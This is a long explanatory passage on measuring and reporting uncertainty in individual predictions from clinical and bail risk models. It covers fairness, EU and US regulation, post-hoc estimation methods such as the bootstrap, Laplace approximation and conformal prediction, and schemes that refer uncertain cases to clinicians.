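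This share is easier to use than an interval because it relates the uncertainty to the decision. But it could mislead a doctor who treated it as a vote. For a third patient, Carla, the three versions give 45%, 45% and 90%. Two of the three are below the threshold, but the average is 60%, so enrolling her has the same expected benefit as enrolling Anna or Ben. Going with the majority would amount to using the median, which Howard warned against.

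The share also doesn't measure how much the doctor would gain by finding out more. Learning which of Ben's versions is right is worth 0.20 units. For Carla it is worth only 0.07, although more of her distribution lies on the other side of the threshold from her average. If her true risk were 45%, enrolling her would be a mistake, but a very small one. A doctor can use the share as a reason to look again, but needs a calculation or clinical judgement to estimate the value of doing so.

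People also differ in where they would set the threshold. Riley and colleagues imagine a man whose estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might reasonably decide against a biopsy. A healthy 40-year-old, who could gain decades of life from early treatment, might worry that his risk could be as high as 10% and ask for more tests. A tool that calculated the share from one standard threshold would suit at most one of them.

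### What patients said they wanted

The fifth and last reason is that patients may ask how reliable a figure is. Riley and colleagues discussed this with patient groups while working on standards for diversity in health data. The groups said they would generally want to know how uncertain predictions about themselves were, to help them make a personal decision. A group for people affected by Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer that mostly occurs in children and young adults, wanted doctors to include uncertainty intervals when explaining a choice of treatment.

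One member of the sarcoma group recalled a consultant giving a patient a 70% chance of survival. The member now wondered how reliable that figure was, and thought that an interval around it might have led to different treatment. It would at least have let the family weigh the benefits against the side effects. The member called it "ethically mandatory" to tell patients about a model's uncertainty, but accepted that some patients and parents would not want to know. The information may change nothing if there is only one treatment.

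People who volunteer to advise researchers are probably more interested in evidence than most patients are, and their comments show that they want the information but not that it benefits them. Riley and colleagues do not recommend that doctors tell patients about the uncertainty by default, because doing so may increase anxiety and reduce trust. They cite an international collaboration on decision aids that also advises care, because people may find uncertainty about a risk unpleasant and hard to understand. None of this is a reason to keep the uncertainty from doctors. The sarcoma group member thought that doctors should have access to the models and an explanation of them even if patients did not.

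### Whether wide intervals protect people with little data

The remaining reason is fairness. A single figure doesn't show how little evidence a model may have about people with unusual combinations of characteristics. Riley and colleagues cite a study by Fanconi and colleagues that estimated the risk that cancer patients starting chemotherapy would need urgent hospital care. The predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for patients of other ethnic groups. Fanconi's team suggested getting further information about anyone whose interval crossed the 20% threshold. Other things being equal, this rule would give more Black patients a closer look.

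*Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI* (2026) takes a similar view of a model that combines several kinds of patient data. Missing data raised the model's uncertainty by 42.2%, and its uncertainty tended to be higher and more varied for rural patients. The paper calls this "equity-aware behaviour". That description fits only if clinics respond to the uncertainty by finding out more about the patient. If doctors ignore the tool instead, rural patients lose any benefit it offers, because their records were poor.

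Bhatt and colleagues describe how that could happen in a hypothetical case where a model predicts the stage of a patient's breast cancer with a 95% interval. The intervals are so wide that they include early cancer for many healthy patients, so doctors lose trust in the model and always override it. They suggest showing the middle half of the distribution instead. That would look less alarming, but the intervals would still be widest for the people with the least data.

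Discounting an uncertain score can harm a person whom the score would have helped. A judge might, for example, detain any defendant whose risk of a new arrest could plausibly exceed 40%. Two defendants each have an estimate of 20%. One resembles thousands of people in the training data and has an interval from 17% to 23%. The other comes from a small community with few records and has an interval from 5% to 45%. The judge would release the first and detain the second, whereas a judge who saw only the 20% would release both. Similar caution in a hospital might get the second person an extra scan. Disclosure is therefore more likely to protect under-represented people in medicine, where caution often means more care, than in a bail court, where it can mean jail. A court could count such doubt in the defendant's favour, but that rule would have to come from the law, because the interval alone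 could be used to justify either release or detention.

The argument also holds only if the intervals are right for the groups they are meant to protect. *Fair Uncertainty Quantification for Depression Prediction* (2025) warns that existing estimates tend to favour majority groups and can fail to cover minority groups adequately. Suppose that a method's intervals contain the true value for 95% of majority patients, who make up 80% of all patients, but for only 70% of minority patients. The overall rate is still 90%. A developer who had promised 90% and checked only the overall rate would find nothing wrong, and doctors would be too confident in predictions for the minority patients, whom disclosure should help.

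A model can be unfair even when its interval is narrow. Bhatt and colleagues discuss a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that used medical spending as a stand-in for illness and severely underestimated how ill Black patients were. More records of the same kind would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong figure. Arrest data have a similar weakness. If the police patrol one district much more heavily than another, its residents will have longer arrest records, and a model may predict their arrests quite precisely without showing how many crimes they commit.

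A wide interval can also have causes other than a shortage of data. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) found wider intervals for older patients and attributed them to other illnesses, competing causes of death and more varied courses of the disease. If that is correct, most of the extra width is aleatoric, and collecting data on more patients like them would not remove it. The paper still recommends that doctors state the greater uncertainty openly when they discuss these predictions.

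The fairness argument is stronger when the reader is the developer. Bhatt and colleagues propose testing a model on data that match the population it will serve. High epistemic uncertainty in that test would suggest that the training data under-represent some groups, and the developer could then collect more records from them. Banerji and colleagues make the same point about face recognition, which was less reliable for women with darker skin because the training images included too few of them. The developer can use the uncertainty to improve the model before any doctor or judge discounts a person's score because of it.

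### What rules and standards ask for

A duty to report a model's accuracy is different from a duty to report how uncertain the prediction is for each person. If a hospital reports that its model ranks 82% of pairs of patients correctly, give or take one point, that figure is the same for Anna and Ben, so it gives the doctor no reason to treat them differently. Even accuracy figures for separate groups, such as women over 80, are the same for everyone in the group.

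The main research standards in medicine focus on the model and the study. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for articles about prediction models, researchers should report confidence intervals for their measures of performance, including for important subgroups. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps reviewers judge the quality and risk of bias of such studies. Riley and colleagues would go further by having developers release what others need to work out the uncertainty for a new patient, such as all 1,000 models from a resampling exercise.

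In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software that counts as a device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software if, among other conditions, the health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Independent review may be difficult if the doctor doesn't know how much evidence lies behind a figure, but the condition concerns the basis for a recommendation and doesn't mention a range. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, the FDA asked manufacturers to examine performance in subgroups, which is again a matter of the model's overall behaviour.

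The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules because it covers both fields. It treats many AI medical devices as high-risk, along with systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess whether someone will offend or reoffend. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions that state "the level of accuracy" to expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. "When appropriate", the instructions must also describe the system's "performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons". These instructions cannot give a separate range for each prediction, despite the reference to "specific persons", because the provider writes them before anyone uses the system on a new patient or defendant. The Commission's text of *Article 15* also requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions.

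The best legal argument for an individual range comes from the rules on understanding a system's output. Article 13 requires enough transparency for users "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The European Commission's text of Article 14 adds that the people overseeing a system must be able "to correctly interpret" its output, to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and to disregard it when necessary. A lawyer could argue that nobody can correctly interpret Ben's 60% without knowing that it might be 20% or 90%. But neither article mentions uncertainty, and Article 14 qualifies its duties with "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could reply that a calibrated figure, good instructions and some training are enough. Wisconsin's highest court also relied on general information in its 2016 *Loomis* ruling, which required written warnings about the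 limits of COMPAS that are the same for every defendant.

These European duties do not apply yet. An EU amending law postponed them in July 2026, and the new dates depend on the kind of system. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the law's text.

| System | When Articles 13 to 15 apply |
|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses, including reoffending assessments | 2 December 2027 |
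| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The last date could matter for RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons already use, if it meets the Act's definition of an AI system. Other systems in use before the rules apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The duties may also be reduced for medical devices, because the amending law allows the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 where the rules for a product already give equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify how.

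The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. A provider that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development, so their drafters could specify whether interpreting a risk estimate correctly requires a range around it.

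## How epistemic uncertainty is estimated for a model that is already trained

Hospitals and courts mostly receive models as finished products, so they can't retrain them differently, and they often can't see the developer's records. They need a *post-hoc method*, which estimates uncertainty after training has ended. Abroshan and colleagues write that researchers have devised such methods "for a general model", and cite the discriminative jackknife, from 2020. But some post-hoc methods need the training records, and others need the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. A method that uses only the model's outputs can't distinguish Anna from Ben, because the output for both is 60%.

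### Refitting the model to resampled records

The most direct method is the *bootstrap*, which produced the 1,000 models in the heart disease example. A developer with 5,000 records draws 5,000 times from them at random, putting each record back after drawing it. Some patients appear several times in the new sample, and more than a third don't appear at all. The developer fits the model to this sample in the same way as before, and repeats the process a few hundred times. Each refitted model estimates Ben's risk. The range of the middle 95% of these estimates is his uncertainty interval, and their variance is the epistemic part of the uncertainty in his prediction.

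Thomassen and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 200 refits. A hospital usually can't refit the model because it doesn't have the development data, so they propose that the developer do the refitting once and deliver a stripped-down copy of every refitted model with the main one. The hospital's software then runs a new patient's data through all of them. Each copy of a logistic regression is only a short list of coefficients, but training a large neural network 200 times may cost too much.

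Logistic regression also has a shortcut, a formula that gives the variance of any patient's estimated risk from the *covariance matrix* of the coefficients. This matrix is a table showing how uncertain each coefficient is and how the coefficients' errors are correlated. In 1,000 simulations by Thomassen's team, the formula and the bootstrap gave very similar results. For a model with ten predictors and a constant, the matrix has only 66 different numbers, which a developer could publish without releasing any patient's record.

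Resampling is less dependable for more flexible models. In the team's simulations, it made predictions from a random forest, which averages many decision trees, look far more certain than they were, and those from a neural network look less certain. A *parametric bootstrap* did better for all five types of model. It keeps each patient's predictors but draws new outcomes from the fitted model, so a patient whose predicted risk of death is 30% dies in about 30% of the simulated datasets. The team's simulations also drew their outcomes from a fitted model, which may have favoured this method. With real patients, the fitted model may have the wrong form, and simulating outcomes from it can't reveal that.

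Neither version covers all the epistemic uncertainty. If software chose the predictors or settings, repeating that step in every refit captures the uncertainty it adds. But it does not capture the choices another team might have made, or differences between hospitals, which accounted for most of the spread in the ovarian tumour study when the samples were large.

### Estimating the effect of leaving out one record

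The *jackknife*, an older method related to the bootstrap, leaves out one record, refits the model and repeats this for every record, so a model trained on 20,000 patients needs 20,000 refits. *Discriminative Jackknife* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) avoids the refitting with *influence functions*, which estimate how the model's weights would change if one record were left out.

A simple example is a model that predicts the average length of stay in its training records for every patient. If ten patients stayed 5 days on average and one of them stayed 14, the average without that patient would be exactly 4. An influence function estimates this result from the rate at which the average starts to fall as the patient's weight is reduced. Assuming that the rate stays constant gives 4.1 days. A second-order correction, which accounts for changes in the rate, gives 4.01.

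For a neural network with n training records, the straight-line estimate is

weights without record i ≈ trained weights + (1/n) × H⁻¹ × g_i.

Here g_i is the *gradient* of the model's loss on record i, or how fast the error on that record changes as each weight changes. H is the *Hessian*, which measures how sharply the average loss curves around the trained weights. Alaa and van der Schaar found that adding the second-order term gave enough accuracy in practice.

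The method then uses two numbers for each training record. One is the size of the error on that record when the model is trained without it. The other is what that same model predicts for the new patient. A nominal 90% interval runs between these limits:

lower limit = 10th percentile of (prediction without record i − error on record i)

upper limit = 90th percentile of (prediction without record i + error on record i)

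The accompanying theorem assumes an infinite series of correction terms and guarantees that such an interval contains the true value at least 80% of the time. In tests on four datasets, the intervals contained the true value in 94% to almost 100% of cases.

All these tests used small networks trained with a squared-error loss to predict a quantity, such as the energy efficiency of a building. The method could therefore suit a model that predicts length of stay, but it is a poor fit for risk estimates because the interval is for the outcome, not the risk. Ben's outcome will be either 1 (he returns) or 0 (he doesn't). If his true risk is 60%, a range must include both values to contain his outcome 90% of the time. A developer could instead keep only the leave-one-out predictions and use their spread to estimate the variance of Ben's risk, but neither the theorem nor the tests cover that use.

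The interval also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. In an experiment with artificial data, the intervals narrowed as the number of training records grew, until they reached a minimum width set by the noise in the outcomes. With thousands of records, leaving one out usually changes the prediction for a new patient very little, so the errors determine most of the width.

The jackknife needs the training records and the weights, so a hospital with only the finished product can't use it. It also needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, which rules out ordinary decision trees. The computation it needs grows with the number of records multiplied by the number of weights, and Alaa and van der Schaar say this limits it to fairly small networks. The jackknife is therefore weak evidence that post-hoc methods work for models in general.

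### Adding uncertainty to the last layer

The *last-layer Laplace approximation* takes less computation and does apply to risks. In many neural networks for yes-or-no outcomes, the last layer is effectively a logistic regression. The earlier layers turn a patient's record into a list of numbers called *features*, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of these to get the logit. The method keeps the earlier layers as they are and replaces each weight in the last layer with a bell curve centred on its trained value. The Hessian sets the width of each curve. If moving a weight slightly would make the model fit the training records much worse, there is little uncertainty about that weight and its curve is narrow.

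The uncertainty in the weights makes the patient's logit uncertain too. Its variance is

v = φᵀ Σ φ,

where φ is the patient's list of features and Σ is the covariance matrix of the last-layer weights. If m is the original logit, the corrected probability is approximately

p ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) uses this formula to analyse a common type of neural network. For two patients who both have a logit of 2, the formula gives these results.

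| Logit variance | Original risk | Corrected risk | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 88% | 80% to 93% |
| 9 | 88% | 72% | 2% to nearly 100% |

The range comes from applying the sigmoid function to m − 1.96√v and m + 1.96√v. The corrected risk approximates the average over all the plausible weights, which is the figure a decision analyst would use for a forced choice. The formula only divides the logit by a positive number, so it never moves a patient's risk across 50%, but it can move it across other thresholds. If doctors treat at a risk of 80% or more, the second patient qualifies on the original risk but not on the corrected one.

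The method needs no retraining, but someone has to calculate the Hessian from the training records and choose a *prior variance*, which is an assumption about how large the weights could plausibly be before seeing the data. A larger value lowers the model's confidence about every patient, even ordinary ones, so the width of the range depends partly on this choice.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the correction makes the model's confidence level off below 100% as a patient's record moves further from the training data, but the confidence can still be very high. The earlier creatinine model was trained on levels between 1 and 3, and the dialysis patient has a level of 8. Suppose that the data fix the risk at a level of 2 almost exactly and leave a standard error of 0.5 on the slope of 1.5. The dialysis patient is 6 units away, so the logit variance is 6² × 0.5² = 9. The original logit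 is also 9, and the corrected risk is still about 99%, with a range from 96% to nearly 100%. The calculation allows for error in the slope but not for the possibility that the straight line stops applying above 3.

Neural networks have a similar problem. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, points out that the last-layer method ignores uncertainty about the features. If the earlier layers give an unfamiliar patient nearly the same features as a familiar one, the logit variance will be nearly the same for both.

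A hospital that lacks the training records and calculates the Hessian from its own patients instead would probably make the predictions for those patients look too certain. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a model to sort newsgroup messages by topic, then estimated its uncertainty using messages from only one subject area, such as science. Each time, the estimates understated the uncertainty most for the area that had supplied the messages.

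Their alternative needs only the weights. The software calculates how much the predicted probability would change if each weight changed slightly, squares these changes and adds them up. This assumes that all the weights are equally uncertain and that their errors are unrelated. On the newsgroup messages, this method ranked cases by uncertainty more accurately than any estimate from a single subject area. However, it gives only a ranking, not a range in percentage points. It can also fail badly far from the data. At a logit of 9, the sigmoid curve is almost flat, so changing the weights hardly changes the probability. For the dialysis patient, the sum would be more than 200,000 times smaller than for a patient with a creatinine level of 3.

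### Measuring distance from the training data

The dialysis patient is easy to detect if the software compares creatinine levels directly. If the training patients had an average level of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a level of 8 is 12 standard deviations above the average. The *Mahalanobis distance* extends this idea to several predictors and accounts for how they vary together. A height of 190 cm and a weight of 50 kg may each be unremarkable among a hospital's patients, but the combination is rare. The software can also measure how far the patient is from the most similar people in the training data.

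In *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020) used an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the record from them. It learns to rebuild the training patients' records, so a large rebuilding error suggests an unusual patient. In their intensive care data, the autoencoder detected unfamiliar groups better than several methods that average the predictions of many models. The autoencoder is separate from the risk model, and a supplier could deliver it alongside an existing product. Building one requires the training patients' predictors but not their outcomes or the risk model's weights.

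A large distance is a warning, but it doesn't show how wrong the predicted risk might be, because a patient may be unusual in a way that hardly affects the outcome. The distance can also be small for a patient who looks ordinary on every recorded predictor but has a rare disease that the record leaves out. Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, note that most of these methods give a single score that can itself be overconfident, and that some networks trained to recognise typical data have rated unfamiliar cases as highly typical.

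*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) calculates a prediction's variance from the distance between a new patient and the training patients, measured inside the network. The method runs the training patients through the finished network once, stores the values that reach the units in one or more layers, and groups similar values to save space. For a new patient, it finds the 50 nearest stored points and gives each unit a variance that grows with the distance from them. It then carries this variance through the remaining layers to the output.

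Bergna's team designed the method to leave the original prediction unchanged, whereas the Laplace correction can change 88% to 72%. Keeping the original predictions is convenient for a hospital that has already checked them on its own patients. The supplier has to provide the weights and a compressed version of the training inputs, but the method doesn't need outcomes or retraining. In the team's tests, it matched or outperformed other strong post-hoc methods at calibration and at detecting unfamiliar cases.

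### Turning a variance into a number of patients

A variance of 0.01 means little to most doctors, but the effective sample size described earlier expresses it as a number of similar patients. Thomassen and colleagues derive the formula by imagining an estimate of the risk made by counting outcomes in N patients with the same record. The variance of that estimate would be p(1 − p) / N, and the effective sample size is the N that makes this equal to the variance of the model's prediction. A risk of 20% with a standard error of 10 percentage points therefore has an effective sample size of 0.16 / 0.01 = 16 patients. With a standard error of 2 percentage points, it is 0.16 / 0.0004 = 400 patients.

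The logit variance v can come from the bootstrap or the Laplace approximation. When v is small, the standard error of the risk is about p(1 − p)√v, so the effective sample size N is about 1 / (p(1 − p)v). For the patient with a risk of 88% and a logit variance of 0.1, N is about 95. At the same logit variance, N is about 40 for a risk of 50% and 10,000 for a risk of 0.1%. This helps to explain why some of the heart attack patients had effective sample sizes larger than the whole training set. N measures the precision of the estimate, not how many similar people are in the records.

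The estimate of epistemic uncertainty also depends heavily on the type of model. Thomassen's team calculated it for the same patients with each of their five heart attack models.

| Model | Median effective sample size |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 |
| Elastic net (a penalised logistic regression) | 1,930 |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 353 |
| Neural network | 193 |
| Random forest | 4 |

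The random forest ran on default settings, and tuning might have improved its result. Logistic regression's higher number does not make it the most trustworthy of the five models, because it assumes a particular shape for the relation between predictors and risk. That assumption lets patients of all kinds contribute to each estimate, but if it is wrong, the predictions will be precise and mistaken. A flexible model assumes less and relies more on the few patients who closely resemble the new patient.

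Thomassen and colleagues suggest telling patients that a prediction is effectively based on a certain number of people of similar age, sex and disease stage. They expect a patient might then ask whether any of those people were women. The effective sample size doesn't show this if sex isn't among the predictors, because who counts as similar depends on the model.

### Conformal prediction

*Split conformal prediction* does not require the model's weights or training records, so a clinic can apply it to a closed commercial product. The clinic does need records of patients whose correct diagnoses it knows and whose data were not used to train the model. Hullman and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which works as follows for a model that gives probabilities for eczema, psoriasis and ringworm.

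The clinic takes 99 patients from its file and scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. If a patient had psoriasis and the model gave psoriasis 24%, the score is 0.76. The clinic wants its lists of possible diagnoses to contain the right one 90% of the time, so it sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes number 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that score is 0.80, the software lists, for each new patient, every diagnosis that would score 0.80 or less, meaning those with a probability of at least 20%.

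| Eczema | Psoriasis | Ringworm | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 2% | Eczema |
| 67% | 24% | 9% | Eczema, psoriasis |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | All three |

The method works because, if a new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score for that patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list contains the true diagnosis. This holds even for a poor model, although its lists will usually be longer. The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the order in which the patients arrived doesn't affect the statistics. It no longer applies if the clinic starts treating children and its file contains only adults.

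The 90% is an average over both future patients and the files that the clinic might have collected. With a threshold set from one file of 99 patients, the long-run rate is likely to be between 83% and 95%. A larger file would narrow this range, but the rate could still differ between kinds of patient.

An exact guarantee for each patient would require assumptions about the data, as Barber, Candès and colleagues note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019). To promise 90% for patients exactly like Ben, a hospital would have to know how the scores vary among them. If the records are detailed enough, no other patient in the hospital's file matches him exactly. Other patients are evidence about him only if we assume that people with similar records have similar outcomes, and the method avoids such assumptions. A hospital can get closer to an individual guarantee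 by choosing groups in advance, such as women over 80, and setting a threshold for each. Each group needs at least nine patients with known outcomes for a useful 90% threshold, and many more for a stable one.

The list comes from the model's ordinary probabilities, which can express aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty, as Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*. Doctors might therefore be wrong to read a long list as a sign that the model knows little about the patient. Two patients might both get 45% for eczema, 45% for psoriasis and 10% for ringworm. For one of them, every plausible version of the model gives these figures, because the two rashes look alike. For the other, half the versions give 90% for eczema and half give 90% for psoriasis, and the displayed figures are the average. The clinic's threshold produces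 the same two-item list for both patients.

The length of a list is also a crude measure. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) points out that length can distinguish at most as many levels of uncertainty as there are possible answers. This is a serious limitation for a yes-or-no outcome. At a 90% level, the lists for Anna and Ben would probably both read "returns, stays well". *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) adds that two lists can have the same length although the rival answers are much less plausible in one than in the other. It proposes measures that use the plausibility of every answer, which would give finer distinctions.

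Javanmardi and colleagues try to bring epistemic uncertainty into the method by starting from a *credal set*, which contains several plausible probability distributions for a patient instead of one. This would distinguish the two rashes. However, their guarantee assumes calibration data that include the true probability of each diagnosis, and a clinic normally records only one diagnosis per patient.

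Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, look instead at *full conformal prediction*, an older version that needs more computation. It adds the new patient to the training data under each possible diagnosis in turn and retrains the model each time. If the model can easily adapt to any diagnosis for this patient, the existing records do little to determine which one is right, so epistemic uncertainty is high. They show that the difference in length between the full and split lists is directly connected to epistemic uncertainty. But the full version also trains on the patients that the split version holds back, which improves the model and shortens the lists, and this works against the first effect. They therefore estimate the model's adaptability directly, which matched the best existing methods in many of their tests.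 Full conformal prediction requires the training data and repeated retraining, so the clinic with a sealed product can't use it.

### Methods built in during training

Developers who are still training a model have more options. In a *deep ensemble*, they train several neural networks, often five, from different random starting points and measure how far the predictions disagree. Using five networks takes five times as much computation for training and for every prediction. *Dropout sampling* uses one network, trained with some of its units switched off at random. After training, the software keeps switching units off at random and runs the same patient's data through the network perhaps 100 times to see how much the predictions vary. This can work on a finished network only if the developer trained it with dropout and the user can change how it runs.

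A *Bayesian neural network* learns a distribution for each weight from the start, and a common version has twice as many numbers to learn as an ordinary network. An *evidential network* outputs an amount of evidence for each answer. For example, 6 units for returning to hospital and 4 for staying well give a 60% risk of return. So do 600 and 400, but the larger total means much less epistemic uncertainty. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) converts networks that other developers have already trained into evidential ones.

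Gillis and Trappenberg still treat deep ensembles as the standard for judging other methods. Networks trained from different starting points tend to reach quite different solutions that fit the data about equally well, whereas dropout and the Laplace approximation consider only solutions close to a single one. The survey rates the last-layer Laplace method low for detecting unfamiliar cases and medium for calibration. It rates several single-network methods that measure distance from the training data about as highly as ensembles for detecting unfamiliar cases, and these methods need much less computation. The ratings rest largely on image benchmarks, and the survey notes that ensembles have less of an advantage when developers calibrate the individual networks.

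For medical records, recent evidence favours distance-based methods. Blattmann and colleagues compared an ensemble, a Bayesian network and a distance-aware network for predicting death from prostate cancer. The three were equally good at ranking patients by risk, but the team judged the distance-aware network's estimates of epistemic uncertainty the most reliable. That network needs special training, so a hospital can't add it to a finished product. The closest substitute is the Bergna team's approach, which needs the supplier's cooperation.

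| Post-hoc method | Training records | Weights | Main cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Needed | Not needed, but must be able to refit | At least 200 refits | Range of risks |
| Discriminative jackknife | Needed | Needed | Grows with records × weights | Range for a measured quantity |
| Last-layer Laplace | Needed | Needed | One calculation after training | Corrected risk and range |
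| Squared gradients | Not needed | Needed | One extra calculation per patient | Ranking by uncertainty |
| Distance | Predictors needed | Needed by some versions | Usually small | Warning score or variance |
| Split conformal | Not needed, but needs other cases with known outcomes | Not needed | Very small | List of possible answers |

A court that receives only a COMPAS score from 1 to 10 could use the last of these methods, but for a yes-or-no outcome such as rearrest, the list would often contain both answers. To learn whether a defendant's score is like Anna's or like Ben's, the court would need more information from the supplier. A set of refitted models or, for a simple regression, a covariance matrix would let it estimate the sampling part of the uncertainty. The supplier can provide either without handing over the original records, so a hospital or court could ask for one when it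 buys the model.

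## The view that uncertain cases should be referred, not labelled

Instead of showing doctors how uncertain a model is, a hospital can let software settle the clear cases and send the rest to a person, who examines them in the usual way. This way, nobody has to interpret a range or a second percentage in a busy clinic. Kaiser and colleagues' middle zone for job seekers works similarly. Loftus, Shickel and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare*, reviewed 30 studies and suggested that doctors could ignore highly uncertain predictions or send them for detailed human review. In one of the studies, a model for detecting diabetic eye disease found more than 85% of the diseased cases when it referred the most uncertain 20% of its decisions.

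### When a referral is worth its cost

C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, published the standard rule in 1970. A model should abstain when the expected cost of an error is greater than the cost of a referral. If every error costs 1 unit and every referral costs c, a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome should abstain when

1 − max(p, 1 − p) > c.

The left side is the chance that the likelier answer is wrong, so the rule refers everyone whose risk is between c and 1 − c.

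In the hospital's follow-up programme, either kind of mistake means a loss of 1 unit compared with the right choice. At a risk of 60%, the software would enrol the patient and be wrong 40% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.4 units. If a review by a senior nurse means a loss of 0.3 units, the hospital should refer everyone with a risk between 30% and 70%, including Anna and Ben. If a review means a loss of 0.45 units, the hospital should refer only patients between 45% and 55%, and the software decides for both Anna and Ben.

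The range of risks that calls for referral is lopsided when one error is worse than the other. Suppose that missing a breast cancer is 100 times as bad as calling back a healthy woman for tests, and that having radiologists read her mammogram is a fifth as bad as calling her back unnecessarily. If her risk of cancer is p, the expected loss is 100p for dismissing the exam, 1 − p for calling her back and 0.2 for a reading. Radiologists should then read every exam with a risk between 0.2% and 80%.

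Abstaining more often reduces *coverage*, the share of cases the model handles, but usually lowers the error rate among those cases. *Binary classification models with "Uncertain" predictions* (Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues, 2017) measured this on 4,335 chemicals, some of which cause genetic mutations. A random forest misclassified 19.2% of them. Setting aside predictions between 49% and 51% cut coverage by 2.1 percentage points and lowered the error rate to 18.6%, which implies that the model had been wrong about nearly half of the chemicals set aside. Widening this range kept lowering the error rate, and the team saw no obvious place to stop. Chow's rule gives a stopping point, but only if somebody can say how bad an error is compared with a referral. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends that developers plot error against coverage before a tool reaches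 patients, and then choose the cut-off with clinicians.

### Allowing for the human's mistakes

The calculation for the follow-up programme assumes that the nurse is always right. If she is wrong about 20% of such patients, a referral counts as 0.3 units for her time and 0.2 for her errors. That total of 0.5 would be more than the 0.4 expected from the software, so the hospital would do better not to refer Anna or Ben after all.

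*Learning to defer* is a family of methods that also estimate where the human is likely to err. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe a well-known medical example, CoDoC. It works with a finished diagnostic model and needs only that model's confidence score. The team, most of them at Google, trained it on past cases for which they had the score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. From these, CoDoC estimates how common each score is for every combination of diagnosis and opinion, which shows the scores at which clinicians have done better than the model. It then refers new cases with those scores to a clinician. It smooths its estimates because, with few cancers to learn from, an exact cut-off would partly reflect chance.

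The team tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. British screening uses *double reading*, in which two radiologists read each exam and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC referred its uncertain exams to double reading, it found as many cancers as double reading alone. Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per exam, and recalls (women called back for more tests) fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000. The test was a simulation using radiologists' past decisions, so it doesn't show how radiologists would behave if they received only the referred exams.

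Referral doesn't always help. The same team studied five commercial systems that use chest X-rays to decide who in Bangladesh needs a tuberculosis test. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of them. For the two most accurate systems, CoDoC did hardly better than the software alone, even when the team trained it on the test cases and allowed it up to ten ranges of scores. The radiologists were more accurate than the software in almost no range of scores.

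### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a more recent design, which Verboom and colleagues tested in the Netherlands. Their software gives each mammogram a cancer score and an uncertainty value. If the uncertainty is high, two radiologists read the exam. Otherwise the software decides alone whether to recall the woman. The team chose the cut-offs on half of a set of 41,469 past exams from Utrecht and tested them on the other half.

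The researchers compared eight measures of uncertainty, some of which used dropout sampling. The best was the entropy of the average cancer probability for the most suspicious region of the image. With this measure, the software decided 38% of exams and referred the rest to radiologists. When an exam with cancer was paired with one without, the software gave the exam with cancer a higher score 96% of the time among the exams it decided, compared with 87% among those it referred. According to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary of the study, a simpler system that referred only the exams with the highest cancer scores had to refer 91% of exams to perform as well as double reading.

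The hybrid system would have missed one cancer that radiologists had found, an early tumour in a 52-year-old. The first radiologist had also rated her mammogram normal, and only the second had flagged it. The software would have made 19% of the recalls without a radiologist. Verboom noted that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggested that radiologists could also check the software's recalls. She told AJMC (2025) that the numbers probably won't apply directly to the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each exam.

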